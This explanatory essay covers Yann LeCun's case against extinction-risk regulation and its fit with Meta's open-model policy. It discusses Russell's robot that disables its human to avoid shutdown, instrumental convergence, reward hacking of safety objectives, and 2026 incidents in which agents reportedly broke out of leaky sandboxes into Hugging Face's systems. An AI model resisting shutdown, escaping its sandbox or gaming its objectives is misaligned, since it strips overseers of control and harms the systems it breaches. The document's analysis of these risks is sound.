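# Yann LeCun's campaign against regulating AI for extinction risk, and how it fitted Meta's policy

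## LeCun's position at Meta and the 2023 dispute over AI rules

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who spent twelve years at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and was its chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. His early research helped make today's AI possible, and he became the best-known researcher to argue in public that the technology does not threaten human survival. From 2023 he also argued that government rules based on fear of extinction would harm open research and leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Meta had its own business reasons to oppose some of the same rules.

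The disputed danger is called existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The usual example is an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone. Mass unemployment would be a disaster but not an existential one, because civilisation could recover from it.

### Career

LeCun received his doctorate in Paris in 1987, worked for a year in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, and joined Bell Labs in 1988, where he developed the convolutional neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes using examples. The convolutional kind applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can detect a pen stroke wherever it appears. Further layers combine such features into letters or faces. Banks used his system to read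 cheques. He has taught at New York University since 2003, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Journalists have since called the three the "godfathers of AI", which is partly why their later split drew so much attention.

Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, FAIR. He ran it for five years and was then chief AI scientist for seven, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. On 19 November 2025 he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company, with Meta as a likely partner, Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

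That company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris, works on "world models", systems meant to represent how the physical world behaves so that a machine can predict the results of its actions. LeCun considers large language models, the systems that produce text in ChatGPT and Meta's own products, a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He gave this account of his move at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive and LeCun its executive chairman, the title he appeared under at an AI summit in India (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026).

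### The 2019 article and the argument on Facebook

LeCun rejected the idea that AI posed an existential risk years before ChatGPT. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American* on 26 September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador attributed the fear of an AI takeover to a confusion between intelligence and the drive to dominate (LeCun, 2019). They defined intelligence as an ability to gain and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it does not supply the goal. In animals, natural selection favoured survival, and among quarrelsome primates it also favoured dominance. They argued that AI systems have no such history, so they will have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. As evidence, they cited orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another. They did, however, tell readers to worry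 about AI weapons and economic disruption.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and a dispute began in the comments at the end of September 2019, according to Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. A forum user preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stay switched on and to gain power, because both help with nearly everything else. If the idea is right, lacking a survival instinct does little to make a machine safe.

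Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, illustrated the point with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby has a small probability, *p*, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, the robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone, and 1 if it presses the button with no penalty. Pressing is therefore the better choice however small *p* is, even if nobody has programmed hatred or ambition into the robot.

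LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic, but he thought the set-up was absurd because only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. In the toy problem, a penalty *c* for harming the human lowers the value of pressing the button to 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. He wrote that nobody argues against cars on the ground that a car without brakes would kill people. He also argued that engineers could revise a machine's objective when it misbehaved, and could build a second AI system solely to disable the first.

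Russell doubted that anyone could write down the right objective in advance, and his best example came from LeCun. LeCun had said that Facebook used to select content to maximise clicks and stopped when the side effects became clear. He saw this as a routine correction of an ordinary mistake. Russell replied that a competent company had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The Facebook case shows that skilled engineers do deploy bad objectives, and that they can repair them while they still control the system. It does not show whether repair would work on a machine more capable than its overseers, which was the possibility that Bengio said he could not completely deny.

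Bengio suspected that the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. LeCun held to a stronger claim: "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such."

The exchange took place more than three years before Meta released its first Llama model, so LeCun cannot have invented his view of extinction to protect that product. But he already worked for Facebook. He pasted into the thread a still older *Vanity Fair* passage, which reports that he told the BBC, while he was Facebook's director of AI research, that robots would not have human drives.

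### What divided the field in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also called for new AI regulators, oversight of large concentrations of computing power, outside audits and legal liability for harm. The institute reports more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. LeCun wrote on Twitter, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," and later deleted the message, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*.

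The proposal that mattered most for LeCun's later campaign came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 16 May 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee, alongside an IBM executive and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away again (quoted in Understanding AI, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*). Under such a licensing regime, a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain AI models. The law firm Pillsbury noted that several senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency.

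Any such regime must define which models it covers. Altman told the senators that they could do this by computing power, though he preferred to do it by what a model can do, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Under a compute threshold, legal duties apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A law might, for instance, require safety tests for every model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate that figure before training starts, whereas they learn what a model can do only by testing it. However, computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

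When a leading firm asks for its own industry to be licensed, outsiders tend to suspect regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Taxi owners who persuade a city to cap the number of cabs are a textbook case. LeCun later made this charge against OpenAI and others.

On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories listed are Hinton and Bengio, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton had recently left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta's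 leadership had signed, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* identified LeCun as the missing Turing laureate.

Altman had criticised the March letter, and the May statement was easier for him to accept because it did not call for a pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail appealed to company heads because it made their technology look powerful and committed them to nothing. That is a guess about motive, but the text does leave policy open. A person could sign it and oppose licences, or favour licences for reasons unrelated to extinction. The critics did not all agree with LeCun. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Meyer quotes, objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing.

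### Open models and Meta's stake

Meta, unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT, released open models, which are AI models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", though their licences may restrict use. ChatGPT, by contrast, runs on computers that OpenAI controls. If the company finds people using it to write malware, it can block those users, change the model or switch it off.

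The developer of an open model gives up these powers when it releases the model. It has no list of the copies held on machines around the world, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change them. Users can also train the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Researchers value open models for much the same reason, because they can examine the weights, adapt them to a new language or a medical task, and keep working whatever the original developer later decides.

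Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody leaked the weights to the public. In July Meta offered Llama 2 as a free download and allowed commercial use. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which is why some programmers refuse to call Llama open source. Meta released further versions in 2024 and 2025.

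Altman's plan would have conflicted with this practice. A company that loses its licence for a hosted model can shut down the service, but Meta could not have recalled Llama 2 from the people who had downloaded it. A regulator who wanted a revocable licence would therefore have had to forbid the release. How much the plan would have affected Meta depended on the threshold, since Altman meant to license only models above a certain level of capability. But Meta planned to keep releasing stronger models, and a threshold that exempted one version might well have covered the next.

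### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which LeCun declined to sign.
- **April 2023:** LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued against the pause in an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, VentureBeat reported.
- **16 May 2023:** Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement without LeCun's name.
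- **13 June 2023:** In Paris, LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.
- **June 2023:** LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto.
- **July 2023:** Meta released Llama 2.
- **October 2023:** LeCun accused the heads of rival laboratories of seeking regulatory capture and signed a statement in favour of open AI that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had organised.
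- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models that LeCun had opposed.
- **19 November 2025:** LeCun announced that he would leave Meta.
- **19 February 2026:** At the summit in India, LeCun said that human-level AI would arrive by gradual progress and not as a single event, according to the Digital Watch transcript.
- **1 October 2026:** *Fortune* published an interview in which LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and called Amodei "deluded"; the article is Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

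## The argument that AI will stay under human control, and the Munk Debate

LeCun set out his case against extinction risk in June 2023, when Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator of the Munk Debate, interviewed all four speakers before they went on stage. The Hub, a Canadian news site, published the transcript. LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people eventually, but he argued that engineers will build such machines slowly and on purpose, will give them no wish to rule, and will either make them safe or stop building them.

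### The premises and the replies

LeCun argued that human-level AI would arrive gradually. He said that it was "not going to just emerge", because engineers would have to build it explicitly. They would begin with systems much less intelligent than humans and run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. If a system misbehaved, they could switch it off and correct the design before building a more intelligent one.

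Bengio told Griffiths that he had changed his mind about the danger partly because the latest advances were "just due to scaling up computing and data size". If more computation produces new abilities without a new design, builders may not know what their next system can do. LeCun accepted part of this, saying that very large models have properties that are "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising". *Munk Debate on AI*, a forum post of October 2025, defends his approach and suggests that testing and correcting step by step may be the most realistic way to make AI safe. This approach works only if the isolation holds and if tests on weaker systems reveal how stronger ones will behave.

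LeCun argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. He cited orangutans, as he had in his 2019 article, and added that the smartest humans are not usually the ones who want to lead. Bengio replied with instrumental convergence, the argument behind Russell's coffee robot, which does not require a machine to want power for its own sake. He added that a machine protecting itself might try to control its surroundings, if necessary by pleasing or fooling the people in them. Tegmark pointed out that people cut down rainforest to make money and drove species extinct as a by-product. Orangutans are fair evidence that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, but weak evidence about whether a machine would resist being switched off because it has a task to finish.

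In 2023, LeCun described AI safety as an engineering problem. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 for safe turbojets, because nobody had invented the machine yet. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the debate, replied that expecting to solve a problem is different from having no problem. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, but only because fire brigades and building codes stop them. An outsider can fairly call the danger small, but the fire chief has to take it seriously every day. Bengio made a similar point on stage, telling LeCun that his proposed solutions implied a problem that needed fixing.

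In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson raised another problem with the turbojet comparison when he spoke to LeCun: aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world, and AI is not. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance must also pass careful tests and win government approval. He said chatbots need no such approval because their risk of major harm is small. But a manufacturer has to show that a new jet engine is safe before it carries passengers, even if earlier engines did little damage.

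LeCun argued that nobody will build dangerous machines because nobody wants them. His example was the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which looked promising until their developers abandoned them as too dangerous. Tegmark thought that competition could overcome such restraint. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that lets AI decide, and the same applies to armies and governments, so everyone can hand over control without anyone wanting the result. He also complained that commercial pressure had already led companies to connect AI to the internet and teach it to write code, despite years of advice not to.

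Tegmark thought restraint was possible and, like LeCun, could point to technologies that people had held back. He praised biologists for supporting a ban on biological weapons and for refusing to clone humans, and he noted that drug companies must satisfy a regulator before they sell a medicine. He thought such restraint required rules binding on everyone, whereas LeCun expected much of it to come from builders and customers themselves.

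**Well-meaning people will have the stronger AI.** LeCun told Griffiths that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, and that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. In a lecture the next year he promised that the "Good Guys' AI police" would take down any evil AI. But moderating content is easier than preventing a catastrophe. A platform can miss some propaganda and still be useful, while a defence against engineered diseases, one of Tegmark's worries, might fail completely if it missed one. Byrnes added that the premise assumes good people will know how to build powerful AI that obeys them, which is the point in dispute.

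### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's confidence rested on a particular design. He told Griffiths that he had found "a potential solution, which we haven't built", and admitted that he did not know whether it worked. The design is objective-driven AI, in which a system plans actions to satisfy built-in goals and safety limits. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described how such a system would choose what to do:

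1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states, with a lower number for a better outcome.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence until the predicted cost is as low as it can make it, carries out the first action or two, and can then plan again.

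Control engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control, for machines whose behaviour they can describe with equations. LeCun wants a machine to learn its world model by observation, much as an infant learns that unsupported objects fall.

The cost module has two parts. Engineers fix the first, the intrinsic cost, and no later training can alter it. The second, the critic, learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be further ahead. In his lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, separated the task from "guardrail" objectives that protect people, and applied the guardrails to every predicted state and not only the last. For a plan of *T* steps leading through states *s*₁ to *s*ₜ, the system minimises roughly

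total cost = task cost(*s*ₜ) + guardrail cost(*s*₁) + … + guardrail cost(*s*ₜ)

A robot might have to carry coffee down a corridor where a child is playing. The direct route has a task cost of 10, but it passes so close to the child that the guardrails add 100. A detour has a task cost of 25 and no guardrail cost. The totals are 110 and 25, so the robot takes the detour. The guardrail serves the same purpose as the penalty *c* in the 2019 coffee problem. LeCun said that his design could be "safe by construction" because this check on its plans is built in. A language model has no such built-in check, and its good behaviour depends on its training and the prompt.

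The guarantee depends on how good the costs and the predictions are. If the robot's guardrail counts only collisions, it assigns no cost to spilling hot coffee on the child. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists spills, drops and excessive force among the hazards that a collision-only cost can omit. It also warns that a limit on average cost can permit a rare catastrophe. A plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster with a cost of 100,000 has an expected cost of 10, and would pass a limit of 20. LeCun's design allows planning for the worst case as well as the average, but in his lecture he listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. In 2025 he said that choosing objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he thought it feasible.

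Byrnes examined the 2022 design in detail and concluded that this unsolved part was the hard part. LeCun had suggested that the intrinsic cost might include something like hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes replied that a robot built to avoid an empty battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people refuse to recharge it. Removing hunger would not be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and many useful tasks create the same incentive.

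LeCun also suggested drives for empathy, such as a lower cost when the machine perceives joy in nearby humans. Because engineers cannot write "joy" as a simple formula, Byrnes supposed that they would ask people to label videos, train a network to imitate the labels, and then freeze that network inside the cost module. The planner would search for whatever scored best, including situations unlike anything in the labelled videos. People kept on a heroin drip, deliriously thanking the machine, might score very well. Freezing the network stops the machine from rewriting its values, but any mistakes in them would also remain.

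Byrnes did not claim that the problem was insoluble. Humans are sometimes kind, so some mechanism for kindness exists, but he said nobody knew how to write it down. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture, including an extra module to check for altruistic behaviour. It concedes that these changes give no "ironclad guarantee".

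Later research gives Byrnes some indirect support. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) predicts that approximate safety objectives will almost certainly be open to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents received warnings from a world model about the results of their actions. Relying more on the predictions did not steadily improve safety, and the strictest version could reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. The agents were not built to LeCun's design, so the result does not refute it, but it does show that adding a world model is not enough to make a system safe.

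### The debate and the vote

The Munk Debate took place at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and then a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. This description comes from *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* by Karl von Wendt (2023), who supported Bengio and Tegmark and called his summary "heavily biased". Von Wendt gave 10 to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

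Mitchell reached LeCun's conclusion for different reasons. She thought AI would remain far below human ability for a long time, because language models learn passively from text and miss what people learn by acting in the world. She told Griffiths that current systems have no desires or agency of their own. She had looked into a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, and found that a human had prompted the model throughout and typed everything in. She thought misuse by bad actors was the only plausible way AI could lead to catastrophe, but expected society's many layers of protection to prevent it. She was also optimistic about government efforts to regulate AI.

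LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about the timing. LeCun expected machines to reach human level and thought they would be safe when they did, whereas Mitchell thought the prospect too remote to worry about. Either view was reason enough to oppose the resolution, but evidence of rapid progress weakens Mitchell's case much more directly than LeCun's.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. The Munk Debates give victory to the side that gains support, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, although almost two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Global Nerdy, a blog, put the gain at 4%. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% would produce the same published totals.

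The video of the debate showed 61% support at the end. The voting system had apparently failed, and the organisers asked the audience to vote by email afterwards. They later posted the 64% figure on their website, so 61% was probably an early count of the replies.

A shift this small is weak evidence that the debate changed minds. Nobody has published the number of people who replied. With a random sample of 500 audience members, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, more than the whole shift. The people who replied were probably not a random sample, since people with strong feelings are more likely to answer an email. The true shift may also have been larger. Von Wendt counted raised hands in the video among the people seated behind the stage and found almost a tie.

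Munk Debates announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their minds, but the figures show just the net change. If 13% had moved towards LeCun and 10% away from him, the result would have been the same.

The vote is even harder to interpret because the resolution gave no probability or date. Tegmark said on stage that his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk "negligible" and compared it to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. A listener who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could reasonably have voted either way.

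### The five-year bet

At the end of the interview with Griffiths, LeCun bet that autoregressive language models would disappear "within five years", or by June 2028. These models produce text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from what came before. He predicted that more controllable systems that could reason and plan would replace them.

His Harvard lecture gave a mathematical reason. Suppose that each token, or piece of text, has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

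P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. The second assumption is false for a model that runs its own code and corrects mistakes when a test fails.

LeCun also told the Harvard audience that language models were not good at reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators. By late 2026 they do all of these things. They prove new theorems, write large programs, and work for hours with tools. They still generate text one token at a time, but developers now train them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A model can therefore use more computation on a harder question by writing more tokens. This weakens an objection LeCun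 raised in 2025, that a model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token however hard the question is.

Language models have become much more capable instead of disappearing, so LeCun's forecast looks likely to fail. He had already moderated it by July 2025, when he said that language models were useful, that he used them himself, and that future systems would still need them to turn thoughts into words. He also suggested that a system that reached human-level intelligence should no longer be called a language model, which makes the forecast harder to test.

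The condition LeCun attached to the bet matters more than the date. He told Griffiths that if scaling up these models did lead to human-level intelligence, they would be "intrinsically unsafe". He doubted that scaling would get there, but the reason he gave for not worrying was that his own design offered a solution. He had not yet built that design in 2023, and other companies have since made the kind of system he called unsafe far more powerful, though he can still argue that the models of 2026 don't understand the physical world.

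### The agent incidents of 2026

During 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, acted outside the limits their developers had intended. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents, which he called "totally preventable" and blamed on poor oversight and bad design. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

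If he is right about the causes, the incidents support his claim that safety is an engineering problem. A leaky sandbox is an ordinary fault that a competent team can find and repair. The incidents can be explained without a machine that wants to dominate anyone.

The same explanation undermines his claim about careful builders. In 2023 he had said that dangerous machines would not come about "just because we are careless", and he had relied on sandboxes to keep early systems harmless while engineers learned from them. Now he was describing leading companies that had built their sandboxes badly and run capable agents inside them. Tegmark had predicted something close to this from companies in a race.

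His remark that the agents did as they were asked also does not address Bengio's worry about machines that pursue an assigned goal by means their owners did not intend. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox to complete a task does this, even if it has no interest in power.

Some people in the industry accept LeCun's diagnosis and are still alarmed. Forlini reports that in the same week an OpenAI safety researcher named the laboratories' weak grasp of cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do "great harm to the world". The incidents were far from an extinction, and developers can repair a sandbox after a break-in, but if a system could cause an irreversible disaster, they would have to isolate it properly beforehand.

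## The argument that licensing would concentrate power, and the Mozilla statement

LeCun's second argument is that licensing AI developers would give control of the technology to a few companies, a disaster he considers much more likely than extinction. Some people who disagree with him about extinction have accepted this argument.

He made the case in a Financial Times interview of 19 October 2023, two weeks before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He gave a fuller version at the United Nations in 2026, in a speech that Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). With his posts on X, formerly Twitter, the argument runs as follows:

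1. AI assistants will stand between people and almost everything they read and learn. In 2023 LeCun predicted that they would replace search engines. By 2026 he thought that people were already asking an assistant instead of going to a primary source.
2. No assistant can be unbiased, so a society needs many of them, for the same reason that it needs many newspapers.
3. Most countries cannot afford to train a leading language model themselves, but they can adapt an open one to their own languages and values.
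4. Licences, compute thresholds and liability for research impose costs that only large firms can bear. Some of the duties are also impossible for an open release to meet.
5. Such rules would therefore leave a few American and Chinese companies in control of what he called people's "entire digital diet".

The fourth step has two problems, the first of which is cost. If a licence requires $5 million in tests and legal fees, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a billion-dollar project and 50% to that of a ten-million-dollar one. A compute threshold can solve this by exempting the smaller project, but the exemption may not last. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $100 million today and the price of computation halves every two years. After ten years the same run would cost about $3 million, and a rule written for the largest companies would also cover small ones unless someone raised the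 threshold. LeCun recalled on X that the United States once restricted exports of fast computers, and that the PlayStation 2 games console exceeded the limit when it came out in 2000.

The second problem is that an open model such as Llama 2 cannot be recalled once it is released, so a revocable licence amounts to a ban on release. A threshold that exempts small groups would not solve this. They would still suffer, because the models they adapt come from developers who are not exempt.

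The third step is weaker than it looks, because high training costs concentrate power even without regulation. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (July 2026) noted that the most capable open models all came from Chinese companies. A country that relies on open models to avoid depending on Californian firms may therefore need Chinese firms to keep publishing their weights.

LeCun's remedy is Project Tapestry, a consortium that held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026. Each partner trains a model on its own data and computers and shares only the weights, which the project combines into a common model that anyone may adapt. If such a model needed a licence, it is hard to see who would hold it, since no single organisation would control the model.

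### Research and products

In a post of 1 November 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun called rules on deploying products "fine" and said they were necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. He objected to regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A duty to report is much lighter than a licence, but LeCun rejected any use of compute thresholds to regulate research.

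Under his approach, a company selling software that reads X-rays would have to prove that the software works, but the laboratory that trained the underlying model would not need permission. One practical advantage is that a regulator can test a product against a definite job, which is hard to do with a model that has thousands of possible uses.

But publishing the weights of a capable model is both research and deployment. Other scientists can study the weights, and anyone else can use them immediately. A criminal who uses them to write malware sells no product, so no product regulator will inspect him. Product rules also come too late for an agent that escapes its developer's sandbox before it goes on sale.

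In the *Financial Times* interview, LeCun applied his turbojet comparison to regulation, which he thought was as premature as regulating jet airliners would have been in 1925. He also called the debate on existential risk premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Once such a design existed, this objection would no longer apply, but the objection that licensing would concentrate power still would, and it might become stronger because control of a more capable system is worth more.

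### What the Mozilla signatories agreed on

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, Mozilla published a short open letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. LeCun signed it and recommended it on X, saying it made the case for open AI platforms.

The signatories concede that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities", because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. But they argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can protect people from "society-scale harm". They warn that rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition.

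The Mozilla statement does not specify which kind of regulation would be wrong. It does not mention extinction, licences or compute thresholds, and it rejects an extreme view, that only closed models are safe. Someone who wanted the government to test the most powerful models before release could consistently sign it, unless they held that view. The signatories also acknowledge different views on "how open source AI should be managed and released", which was the question in dispute.

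The claim about scrutiny is drawn from ordinary software, where outsiders find a flaw in public code and the maintainers issue a correction. This works well for honest users, who install the correction, but less well when the flaw is that a model can help someone build a weapon, because anyone who wants that help will keep the old copy.

The letter has 1,821 signatures. The names at the top include Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace laureate; Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia; and Audrey Tang and Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital ministers of Taiwan and France. Some signatories had money at stake, including three from Mistral, a French company that releases open models, and one from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others were critics of large technology companies, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Two listed Meta as their affiliation: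 LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led the FAIR laboratory he had founded.

By signing, Meta's two most senior scientists publicly supported openness, but they did not commit the company, since employers were listed only to identify the signatories. Nor did everyone who signed necessarily agree with LeCun about extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the Mozilla letter five months after signing the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Between the two, he explained himself in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), writing that people should worry about catastrophic AI risk and that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

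LeCun's full argument does appear in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a blog post that two signatories of the Mozilla statement published a week after it. They quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued that licensing language models would increase concentration and might make AI more dangerous. They also complained that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open AI. But they praised much of Biden's order, wanted stronger enforcement of competition law, and warned that companies can use open source to consolidate their own power, a warning that could apply to Meta.

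### The disputes on social media

In April 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. The fullest account, Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023), is hostile. LeCun compared intelligent machines to corporations, which can do more than any one person and which society keeps in order through law. Yudkowsky doubted the comparison because people "scale very poorly". He was not sure that Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. If he is right, experience with companies is of little help in understanding how to control a mind better than any human's.

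Mowshowitz also objected that the East India Company, one of the first large corporations, acquired armies and took over a good part of the world. The example is awkward for LeCun's later argument too. In April he offered companies as evidence that law can restrain powerful things, but in October he warned that a few companies might control everyone's access to knowledge. He can hold both views if competition does much to restrain companies and licences would weaken it, but then corporate law does not restrain them by itself.

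LeCun also accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers, and Yudkowsky retorted that Facebook had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. Neither charge bears on whether AI is dangerous. In the same period, LeCun wrote that the worst outcome was that nobody would find a way to make AI systems safe "and we won't deploy them". A reader of Mowshowitz's post observed that, if so, the disagreement was about how much warning people would get and whether companies like Meta would reliably stop. The reader thought LeCun's position should lead him to support efforts to measure the danger and institutions that could slow development.

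The argument over lobbying began on 29 October, three days before the summit. Tegmark thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for recognising that the case for existential risk could not be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture, while Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. He wrote that if the campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he and Tegmark would both call a catastrophe. (The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI instead of Amodei, but LeCun's post names Amodei.)

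According to LeCun, Tegmark argued that existential risk and open-source AI were separate questions. Logically, Tegmark was right, because a danger is no smaller when someone profits from warning about it. But a government choosing a rule has to consider both questions together, since a rule that reduces one danger can increase the other.

Hassabis answered two days later in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago republished as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He listed three risks: present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of controlling very capable systems, which he did not want to leave until "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". He described misuse as a question of who has access to the systems. This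 concern is a reason to restrict some open models even if extinction is impossible, and accusing him of seeking regulatory capture does not rebut it.

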